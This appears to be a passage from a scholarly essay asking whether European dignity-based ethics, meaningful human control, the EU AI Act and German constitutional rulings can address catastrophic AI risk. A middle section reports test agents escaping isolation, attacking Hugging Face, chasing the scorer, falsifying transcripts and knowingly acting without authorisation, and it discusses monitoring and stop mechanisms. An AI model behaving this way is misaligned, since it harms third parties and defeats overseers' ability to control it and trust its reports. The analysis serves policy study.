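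Jonas has a partial answer, because he limits his rule to cases where the existence or essence of humanity is at stake. The Medicare portal case falls far short of that. His rule isn't needed to conclude that OpenAI should have kept its agent away from the server, and it would not have forbidden OpenAI to train the model. Most innovations likewise fall under ordinary rules about safety and negligence, even if they could kill many people. Jonas's rule begins to apply when the same persistence appears in a system that no one might be able to stop.

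However, someone has to decide when that point has been reached, and the company that wants to build the system usually knows the most about it. If the company makes the forecast itself, it can place every project just below the threshold. Jonas's rule therefore needs something like the independent evaluation that Australia is planning. Jonas also gives no number for how small the chance of disaster must be before it no longer counts.

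Jonas's other limit allows a statesman to risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but never to achieve a supreme good, so the promise of curing most diseases would not justify endangering humanity. But an AI developer could get around this limit by arguing that it is averting an evil, because a reckless competitor or a hostile state would otherwise build the system first. The rule does not protect against this argument, because both the developer and its critics can then point to a forecast of disaster. A duty to cooperate with rivals would help more, but it would have to come from outside the rule.

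### What an ethics council could take from Jonas

European ethics bodies already use ideas close to Jonas's. The European Group on Ethics' principle of sustainability, which extends to the future of humankind, is very close to his imperative, though the group gives no source for the wording. The German council's summary names no philosopher in its paragraphs on responsibility, and its five-place relation of responsibility applies as well to trivial damage as to the end of the world.

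Jonas's theory would be hard to adopt in full. He bases the duty to preserve humanity on the metaphysical claim that the existence of beings who can be responsible is good in itself. A council whose members range from theologians to lawyers is unlikely to agree on that. A duty to the idea of humanity is also hard to reconcile with an ethics of dignity, which protects each person and forbids treating people merely as a means of continuing a valuable species.

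The political consequences could be even more serious. In the same book, Jonas considered whether an autocracy could impose unpopular sacrifices more easily than a democracy, and thought that in some respects it could. A council that counts democracy among its principles can hardly follow him in this. Citizens who gave up all say over technology in order to survive would lose part of the authorship that the rule was meant to protect.

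A council could adopt only part of Jonas's argument and still gain a good deal. It would not need his metaphysics, because the duties towards future generations in the Charter's preamble already give it a reason to care whether those generations exist. It would mainly need his shift from responsibility for damage to responsibility for danger, and his principle that no one may gamble with everyone's existence. Together these would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy an authority with the power to refuse before running a system that might escape control.

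## Can the demand for human control cover systems that escape it?

An authority with the power to refuse needs to know what to require of a developer. European ethics bodies already demand that humans stay in control of AI. The second half of the integration claim rests on this demand, since a system that escapes human control would be the worst possible breach of it.

### From dignity to control

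The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) gave an argument for the demand in its 2018 statement. In steps, it is this:

1. Autonomy is part of human dignity. Machines lack it, so they cannot acquire the moral standing of a person.
2. Human rights rest on dignity, so people must be able to intervene and take part in matters that concern them and their environment.
3. It is therefore wrong to manage people as one manages objects or data, even where the technology would allow it.
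4. People must be able to decide which values technology serves and which final goals are worth pursuing. They may not leave this to machines, "no matter how powerful they are".
5. Taking responsibility is part of being a person, and nobody can shift it to a machine.
6. Responsibility requires control, so humans must ultimately remain in control.

The second step is the most useful here because it requires that people be able to intervene, which they cannot do with a system that nobody can stop, even if it treats everyone well. Suppose software ran a country's water supply flawlessly but no longer accepted instructions. It might be hard to find anyone who had been wronged, yet people would have lost the power to intervene in a matter that concerns them. The EGE's argument therefore covers more than the wrongs to persons that the exclusion claim allows for, because it also requires that certain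 things stay under human control.

The fourth step applies less well to loss of control. It was written with delegation in mind, as when a government lets a scoring system rank its citizens, whereas an escaping system takes over matters that nobody entrusted to it. But the phrase about power does rule out the tempting argument that a machine much wiser than people should choose their goals for them.

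The last two steps also raise a difficulty. If people are responsible only for what they control, a company that has lost control of its system could claim it is no longer responsible. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody would be.

### A principle from the weapons debate

The EGE took its conclusion from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners had proposed the principle of meaningful human control. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

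*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections to autonomous weapons. Robots may be unable to tell civilians from combatants or to judge how much force is proportionate. It may be wrong in principle to let a machine decide who lives and dies, however well it does so. And it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 answered all three by demanding that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", remain in control of decisions about lethal military operations.

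The EGE's version has almost the same wording but isn't restricted to military operations. The wording is probably so similar because Jeroen van den Hoven was the statement's sole rapporteur, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). His paper with Filippo Santoni de Sio, published nine days before the EGE adopted the statement, proposes extending the principle to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. The EGE's stated reason for the extension is that the software in these weapons is not very different from civilian software.

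The AI safety camp shared this principle and was using it three years before the EGE wrote. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it.

The demand for human control has not yet produced a treaty, and it can have wide support without binding the states that most want autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to work on a possible accord for two more years, without settling whether the rules would be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but decisions in this forum need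 consensus, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper because nobody had said precisely what meaningful human control was. They drew on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in the philosophy of free will, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man, for example, may see someone in trouble in the street but be unable to leave the house to help. He is excused because he recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to people and machines working together.

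They call the first condition *tracking*. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change whenever the relevant reasons or facts changed. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It made no mistakes, but it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results therefore do not establish tracking, which depends on what a system would do in cases nobody has tried.

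The reasons a system responds to can come from someone other than the person at the controls. A self-driving car should respond to the traffic rules set by a public authority, even if the driver interprets them differently. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

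The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody meets the condition, and the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if everyone means well.

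Tracing also deals with the difficulty in the EGE's argument. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. In the same way, a developer cannot use its system's escape as an excuse if it chose to run the system when it could have known that this might happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as someone to blame for it.

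### How close this comes to alignment

Tracking is very close to what safety researchers call alignment. Both concern whether a system will do what people want in situations that differ from its training, and for both, past success is weak evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of uncontrollable AI, in which software supposedly learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by whether the sky was cloudy. The EGE also wants systems whose effects "align" with a plurality of human values and rights, though it probably meant the word in its everyday sense.

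Meaningful human control demands more than alignment, however. A system could do exactly what people have reason to want without anyone understanding it. It would then satisfy tracking but fail tracing. If it also chose a society's final goals, the EGE would object no matter how well it chose, because people would no longer be making the choice. A safety researcher might regard such a system as a success, at least if it were certain to keep doing what people have reason to want.

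Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about this. Jessica Heesen and Holger Hoos raised the same question about alignment at the German press briefing in 2023. For some machines, the answer is fairly settled. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. This would be much harder for an AI agent that can take on almost any task, because nobody can list in advance the reasons that might matter.

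Neither condition explicitly requires an off switch. A system that tracked human reasons perfectly would not need a separate rule about stopping, because it would stop whenever the right people had good reason to stop it. But people most need a way to stop a system when tracking has failed, and a system that does not respond to their other reasons may not respond to their reasons for stopping it either.

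### Reversing a decision and stopping a system

European texts use "control" for two powers. The first is the power to contest or reverse a decision about somebody. For example, if software rejects a woman's claim for disability benefit, she can appeal, and an official can grant the benefit. The second is people's ability to stop a capable system at all.

An agency may have the power to stop a system without the power to reverse its decisions, or the other way round. It could switch off its benefits software at any time and still give applicants no way to appeal. Or its officials could reverse any refusal but be unable to shut the software down, because nobody remembers how to pay benefits without it. Still, an official's correction helps an applicant only if the software that pays out the money accepts it. So if people lose the ability to stop or correct a system, they will sooner or later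 lose the power to reverse its decisions too.

Having both powers doesn't guarantee that people can use them well. In *AI and Ethics*, a talk at the European Parliament's library, van den Hoven (2023) warned that people can come to depend on an AI system for their knowledge. An operator who overrules it then takes a moral risk that he cannot justify at that moment, and he becomes in effect one of the system's components. This loss of control is subtler than an escape, but it also matters for catastrophic risk, because the operator may hesitate to press the button even when it works.

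### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, covers both powers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text of July 2026. The article applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to spot unexpected behaviour, which is close to the first half of tracing.

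The article secures control by making it a condition of sale. A company that could not build a way to stop its high-risk system could not lawfully put it on the EU market. But providers must build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might argue that a reliable stop was not feasible and that its customers should take precautions instead. This reading would defeat the article's purpose in the worst cases, and a court could well reject it, because the first paragraph requires effective oversight without either qualification.

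As an engineering requirement, the article presupposes that the system can be controlled. A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, the button reaches every running copy of the system, and the system does not work around it. There is little reason to doubt these conditions for software that sorts job applications, but they are less certain for agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks.

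### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got around these restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

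Article 14 probably did not apply to such tests, regardless of where they took place. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, points out that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The incident therefore tests the idea behind the article and the two conditions, rather than anyone's compliance.

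Tracking failed because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill, while the agents were pursuing a passing score. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, the failure follows the same pattern as the imaginary hospital software, which shortened the waiting list without treating the patients.

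METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes written reasoning in which one agent describes the action as "arguably unauthorized" and then returns to the goal. Like the agoraphobic man who knows he ought to help, the agent correctly described the reason, but this had no effect on what it did next.

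OpenAI found afterwards that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is good news for its customers, but tracking requires a system to respond to reasons in a wide range of circumstances. OpenAI deliberately ran these tests without those safeguards and relied on the isolated environment instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of control. They suggest keeping self-driving cars that cannot deal with cyclists away from them by giving the cars their own lanes, which works only as long as the cars cannot leave those lanes.

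Tracing worked little better. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the evaluations, and they advised that it need not be stopped. When agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response did not grasp the significance of the messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This is much like the case of the programmers and the commanders, in which some people know enough but others have to decide.

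OpenAI could presumably have halted the tests during the attack, but nobody there knew it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after a new alert the day before. It then stopped the evaluation. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything involving the family of models mainly responsible, but staff later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The company is still building tools to halt evaluations quickly across all its systems.

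The agents also interfered with the records that overseers depend on. METR found that agents had made small falsifications to fool the scorer in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and that the manipulation it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see. That is reassuring about this case, but more successful tampering could, like the hospital software's incomplete weekly reports, make a working stop button useless because overseers would not know when to press it.

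The loss of control was partial and temporary, since people regained control within days of looking for the problem. It shows that the weak points in Article 14's assumptions are real, but not that a future system could evade a determined attempt to shut it down.

### A prohibition without a method

The EGE demands that people be able to intervene, so a developer violates its standard by running a system that it cannot reliably watch and stop, even if nothing goes wrong. By that standard, OpenAI was at fault before any agent reached Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Under an ethics of human control, the absence of human direction is part of the company's fault and cannot excuse it.

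The same reasoning applies to a system that could permanently escape human control, and it supports placing the burden of proof on developers, a rule a council could adopt from Jonas. That rule would meet the hardest of the three tests of inclusion, because the risk would have changed a recommendation. The EGE did not take this step, but nothing in its derivation of the principle rules it out, so the integration claim is right that the principle covers such systems.

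The principle that humans must remain in charge does not specify how to keep control. OpenAI's plans show what a method might involve. Monitoring software reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Humans would exercise this control mostly in advance, by deciding when the software should stop the agents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not object to that in principle, because they do not think a controller has to be close to the action. Engineers would have to determine whether the monitoring works. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement after studying the attack.

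If no method exists for keeping some future system under human control, the demand for human control still clearly implies that the system should not be run. The demand is less helpful when a method exists but might fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond. Carmakers can adjust such a threshold as accidents reveal mistakes, but no one could adjust it after a permanent loss of control.

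## Can an ethics of dignity weigh small chances of enormous harm?

No developer can prove with certainty that a system will stay under control, so someone has to decide what chance of losing control is acceptable. People who prioritize catastrophic risk often multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. An ethics of dignity seems to forbid this method, because it rules out weighing some people's lives against others'. If so, that is a problem for the integration claim, since dignity could cover catastrophic risk in principle without providing a way to judge how much it matters.

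### Eight million expected deaths

Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The argument for giving this risk priority goes like this:

1. 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000, so the expected number of deaths is eight million.
2. An expected death counts for as much as a certain one.
3. When people cannot prevent every harm, they should do whatever prevents the most expected deaths.

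On these premises, a programme that cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.09% would be worth as much as saving 800,000 people for certain. The figures are much larger if future people count too. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that ten million billion people could still live on earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

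Someone who reasons from dignity can accept much of this argument. The first step is only arithmetic, and counting each person once respects their equal worth. Probability matters too, because imposing a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed on even one person is serious, and here the developers would impose it on everyone.

But eight million deaths is an average, and neither possible outcome matches it. In 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining case everyone does. The figure doesn't describe any group of victims, and no person suffers the total. A patient who will certainly die without an operation has a claim of her own, and someone who reasons from dignity will not agree that a large enough number of expected deaths automatically overrides it. The third step also sets no limit on what may be done to remove the danger. If eight million expected deaths are at stake,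 killing a thousand innocent people to prevent them would seem justified.

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk would refuse that bargain. They use the sum to choose which problem to work on, but accept that some ways of solving it are wrong. Dignity therefore conflicts with the third step as a general rule, and some people in the AI safety camp could agree with members of a European ethics council in rejecting that rule.

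The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies complained that trolley problems invite "a calculating approach", but it did not claim that numbers never matter. Its interest in earlier design decisions is a reason to examine AI systems early, not to ignore small risks.

### The hijacked airliner

Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled on a law that allowed the state to kill a few people to save many. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use to kill people, if nothing else would avert the danger. Six frequent flyers challenged the Act before the court.

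The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in such an emergency, and because shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the passengers and crew. They are already helpless in the hijackers' power, and the state too would treat them as objects if it shot them down, "killed as a means to save others". The judges held that every human life has equal value, and they did not compare the number of people on board with the number on the ground.

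The judges also rejected three attempts to get around this. Dignity does not depend on how long a person has left, so it makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway. The judges called it a "preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to being shot down. And to regard the passengers as part of the weapon is to deny that they are people. The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough. A pilots' association had told them that fighter crews get only vague information and that the hijackers' aims usually remain uncertain to the end. Anyone who proposed killing people to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to rely on a forecast that was probably even less reliable.

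The constitutional lawyer Lepsius writes in a commentary that the case was about whether security may override the lives of individuals, and that the Court's answer was "Definitely not". That is right about innocent people, but the judges had no objection in principle to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, who are responsible for what they have set in motion and can still turn back.

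This is a mild restriction on AI policy. Refusing a licence or switching off a machine kills nobody, and an AI system running on its own is much closer to the unmanned aircraft than to the airliner. The developer loses money and some freedom, but the state may restrict that freedom for good reasons. The ruling would matter if the only way to stop a system were to bomb a data centre with technicians inside. A law permitting that would face the same objection as the Aviation Security Act.

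It is less clear whether the objection would hold when humanity's survival was at stake, because German constitutional law has not settled whether the ban on sacrificing innocent people has an exception for such cases. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the idea that people may have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community if this is the only way to save it from attacks aimed at its collapse and destruction. It left the point open because a hijacked airliner does not threaten the existence of the state. An AI system that escaped control might do so, though "attack" would be a poor word for something nobody had directed.

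The German Ethics Council took a similar position on scarce intensive-care beds in *Solidarity and Responsibility during the Coronavirus Crisis* (2020). It held that the state may not assess the value of lives or prescribe whose life doctors should save first. It also assumed that the state should save as many people as it lawfully can. An ethics of dignity can therefore consider how many people are saved, as long as it does not allow anyone to be sacrificed to save more.

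### The duty to protect

The same judgment shows that dignity can require the state to act as well as limit what it may do. Defenders of the Aviation Security Act argued that the state had to protect the people on the ground, and the judges agreed. They derived this duty from Article 1 of the constitution and said that it extends to each individual's life. The state may choose how to fulfil the duty, though in special cases there may be only one effective way, which it must then use. It may use only means that the constitution allows.

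Dignity thus leads to a prohibition on killing innocent people and a duty to protect life. The prohibition has a fairly definite content, but the duty does not, because there are many ways to make people safer and parliament has to choose among them. The Federal Constitutional Court explains in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), a ruling on climate law, that it will find a breach of the duty only if parliament has done nothing, chosen measures that are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or fallen significantly short of the goal.

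The duty fits catastrophic risk better than the exclusion claim suggests, because it begins before anyone is harmed and, for environmental pollution, applies "regardless of who or what circumstances are the cause". The exclusion claim limits dignity-based ethics to wrongs with a culprit, but the judges did not require one. They were discussing pollution, and no German court seems to have extended the point to AI, but it would be odd if the right to life protected people from floods and not from harm caused by software.

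### A reactor in Kalkar

The duty to protect would be of little use against unlikely catastrophes if the state could wait until they became likely. The leading case on this began in 1972, when the authorities granted the first construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, Germany. The station was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that can produce more fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The administrative court that heard his appeal thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology and referred the matter to the Constitutional Court.

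The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Atomic Energy Act. But the judges held that, given how terrible a nuclear accident could be, even a remote probability of one is enough to trigger the state's duty to protect. They also read the Act as requiring that the probability of an accident that authorities may accept be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the harm would be. Licensing authorities have to ensure "the best possible protection against dangers and risks" in light of current science and technology.

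The idea was familiar to German lawyers. Marburger (1981), writing on technical safety law, explains that a legal "danger" depends on both the probability and the extent of the harm, so even a remote possibility of harm can count as a danger in exceptional cases.

This looks like an expected-value calculation in legal terms. Suppose the authorities accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. If the permitted probability had to be inversely proportional to the harm, they could accept no more than a one-in-eight-trillion chance per year of killing eight billion. Nobody could show that a new technology met that standard.

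The Court set no such proportion, however. It used probability and harm to decide how careful the operator must be towards the people nearby. Someone reasoning purely from expected value would also estimate how many people might die for lack of electricity if the reactor were never built, and subtract that number from the expected deaths from an accident. An ethics of dignity can follow the Court's approach with AI by holding developers to a higher standard of care when more people are at risk, without permitting anyone to sacrifice a smaller number.

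#### Residual risk

In *Kalkar*, the Court also accepted that some danger remains. The Atomic Energy Act allows a licence even if the authorities cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The judges reasoned that demanding such certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and forbid almost every use of technology. Once the authorities have excluded an accident as far as practical reason allows, citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty. Rybski describes this *Restrisiko*, or residual risk, as a burden of living in a society. He notes that the Court has applied the concept consistently since 1978 despite controversy.

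Some opponents of nuclear power read the right to life much more strictly. *Wehrt euch, leistet Widerstand* ("Defend yourselves, resist"), from the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, argues that nobody may include a risk to the lives of uninvolved people in a calculation. The risk must be ruled out, and anything less is unconstitutional. It adds that calculated dangers eventually become real, usually sooner than predicted. This strict reading is perhaps the most natural one for someone who takes "inviolable" literally, but it would forbid road traffic as well as reactors. It also doesn't help set priorities, because it rules out a slightly dangerous factory just as firmly as a technology that might end humanity.

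*Kalkar* gives little support to an AI developer who argues that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is a residual risk everyone has to live with. A risk is residual only after the best available protection is in place, and a developer still working out how to monitor its systems has not yet provided that protection. The judges tolerated the breeder reactor partly because it was a prototype, and parliament would not decide on industrial use until the 1990s at the earliest. Until then, they held, all branches of the state had to make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and parliament might have to reconsider its policy if circumstances changed.

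That patience depends on being able to decide again later. The Kalkar reactor never went into operation. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government resumed its exit from nuclear power and planned the last shutdown for the end of 2022, though Kersten (2012) wondered whether this was really the farewell to residual risk. Parliament could change its mind because engineers can shut a reactor down. Nobody could make a similar decision after permanently losing control of an AI system. The people exposed to the risk from Kalkar also lived mostly in a country whose parliament had to answer for it, whereas a risk of extinction falls on billions of people who have no vote where the developer works.

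### The end of the world as a legal complaint

If a remote probability of harm can be enough to stop a project, somebody could try to stop any project by describing a horrible result. A German woman feared that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) held her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges as saying she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". They added that, according to overwhelming scientific opinion, the experiments posed no danger.

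The woman alleged the greatest harm imaginable, but that did not make up for the missing explanation. The Court requires a credible way in which the harm could come about before it gives the size of the harm any weight. This protects it from a well-known weakness of expected-value reasoning. If the imagined harm is large enough, multiplying it by almost any probability above zero gives an enormous result, so the most extreme claims dominate the decision even when they are implausible.

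Loss of control over AI would have a better chance of meeting this requirement. Hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, so scientific opinion is at least divided. Researchers can also describe the steps by which a system might begin to resist correction, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face took some of those steps. But the requirement applies to each scenario separately. Bareis and colleagues found many unsubstantiated claims in the papers they reviewed, and such claims should fail the requirement, as the black hole claim did.

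Lawyers often discuss such cases in terms of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible damage. The principle limits how much evidence the state may wait for before acting on its duty to protect people. If that duty applied only to proven dangers, the state would act too late to prevent irreversible harm, and without the duty, the principle would leave open whom precaution should protect. In its climate ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court gave precaution a constitutional form. Where the science is uncertain, parliament must take account of "sufficiently reliable indications" that serious or irreversible harm is possible, so a frightening possibility alone is not enough. The judges based this requirement on the constitution's environmental article, so it does not automatically apply to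 AI.

### Burdens shifted to the future

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. The complainants in the climate case, who included children and people from Bangladesh and Nepal, wanted faster cuts. They argued mainly that the state had failed in its duty to protect them. The judges thought the target might be politically unambitious, but they rejected this argument because parliament had acted and was aiming at climate neutrality, and because flood defences and cooler cities could reduce some of the damage.

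The complainants living in Germany won on other grounds, which the judges had partly worked out themselves. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so a country that wants to keep warming below a certain limit has only a fixed amount left to emit. If the law lets people use up most of it before 2030, later cuts will have to be sudden and severe. Almost everything people do causes emissions, so those cuts would restrict almost every freedom. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act violated fundamental rights because it did not sufficiently specify how reductions would continue from 2031. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to correct this.

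The judges asked whether today's law would later force people into a position where only harsh measures were left, rather than counting future victims. Similarly, a parliament that let hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI systems nobody could reliably stop might leave its successors to choose between a dangerous system and no electricity. A constitutional complaint about this would be difficult, though, because there is no AI equivalent of the carbon budget, which scientists use to estimate how much room for emissions is left. The argument also depends on there being people whose freedom could be restricted, so it works better for a gradual loss of control than for extinction.

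One passage in the ruling bears on extinction. Some complainants had claimed a special right to an ecological minimum standard of living, but the judges saw little need for it because existing fundamental rights already oblige the state to protect people from environmental destruction of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". They took that phrase from the court's earlier order on the CERN experiments, which one woman expected to end the world. Germany's highest court has therefore said that rights founded on dignity cover apocalyptic harm, at least when that harm is environmental.

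### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation depends mostly on people not yet born, and German law treats them differently from the living. The Federal Constitutional Court held that neither unborn individuals nor future generations as a whole have fundamental rights that anyone could assert for them. The complainants succeeded because they would still be alive after 2030. But the state's duty to protect life can include future generations as what German lawyers call an objective duty, which binds the state although no future person holds a matching right. The judges considered this duty especially important where a process is irreversible.

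The environmental article of Germany's constitution, quoted in the Universal Rights Group's *No more procrastination on climate change, says German Constitutional Court*, also mentions responsibility towards future generations. But it protects "the natural foundations of life and animals", so it might not cover an AI catastrophe that killed people without damaging forests or rivers.

A duty to leave future people a habitable planet assumes that there will be future people. It does not imply that the state must ensure they exist. Hans Jonas thought humanity had a duty to ensure that future people exist, but the judges did not need to decide whether it does.

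In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the German lawyer Silja Vöneky argues that human rights can ground the governance of existential risk without any such additional duty. Her work is close to the tradition at issue here, since she was a member of the German Ethics Council when it wrote its 2014 opinion on the misuse of biological research. She argues that international law has no general set of rules for existential and global catastrophic risks, and that any new rules would need a basis that states with very different moral outlooks could accept. Human rights are a good candidate because most states have already bound themselves to them by treaty. The right to life obliges states to protect people from dangers that private companies and laboratories create. Other rights, such as the freedom of research, oblige states to justify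 any restrictions they impose. Vöneky also thinks that a human rights framework can include weighing risks against benefits, provided that this never overrides rights that allow no exceptions.

Vöneky's argument is close to the German judges' approach, extended to the whole world. It answers the charge that an ethics of rights must either ignore numbers or let them decide everything. It also explains why states must act against a risk that would kill everyone alive. But a right belongs to somebody, so the argument is strongest for people who already exist, and it does not give rights to Bostrom's ten million billion possible people.

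The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks they should not count in this way at all. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) she applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The reasons for rejecting a principle must be personal, meaning that they concern what living under it would mean for an individual. People cannot combine their reasons to outweigh one person's stronger reason. This makes contractualism closely related to an ethics of dignity.

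Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent many people from being born. She does not think this makes extinction wrong, because someone who never exists is not there to be deprived of anything and has no standpoint from which to object.
- It would end rational life and civilisation. This too is not a reason of the right kind, because the loss is not a loss to any particular person.
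- It could bring existing people pain or an early death. They can certainly object to that.
- It could harm existing people in other ways, for instance by making them despair or robbing their projects of their point. They can object to that as well.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be wrong for the third reason, and probably for the fourth too. If everybody freely decided not to have children, though, and nobody suffered from it, humanity could die out without anyone having done wrong. Jonas would have been appalled, and European ethics bodies would probably hesitate, since the EGE wants humankind to go on prospering. But they can oppose a dangerous AI system without settling the matter, because such a system threatens the living as well as the unborn.

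### A remote catastrophe or a certain harm

Finneron-Burns explains what would make extinction wrong, but her kind of theory runs into difficulty over how much a small chance of it should count. Suppose a government can afford either an operation that will save one patient's life or an inspectorate that would remove a 0.1% chance of extinction. If the government may only compare one person's claim with another's, the patient's certain death outweighs anyone else's one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Most people will find it absurd that the government should then pay for the operation rather than protect everyone else on earth.

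Some contractualists avoid such results by considering what will actually happen to people rather than the chances they face beforehand. Suppose each of eight billion people had a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from a contaminated medicine. About eight million would die, and although nobody knows who they are, it is practically certain that some people will have the strongest possible complaint, so the government should act for their sake. A 0.1% chance of extinction also means eight million expected deaths, but either everyone dies or no one does, so there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will ever have such a complaint. This approach therefore supports preventing extinction much less strongly than it supports dealing with the medicine. Someone who finds a 0.1% chance of losing everybody at least as alarming as eight million scattered deaths will have to give some weight to the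 number of people harmed.

The German judgments avoid the absurd result because they do not rely on comparing people one by one. A government that knew of a credible danger to the whole population and did nothing would breach its duty to protect, however many operations it had paid for. The duty sets a minimum level of protection against each danger, and that minimum rises with the harm. This is enough to require inspections and to refuse a licence when a developer cannot show it has taken the best available precautions.

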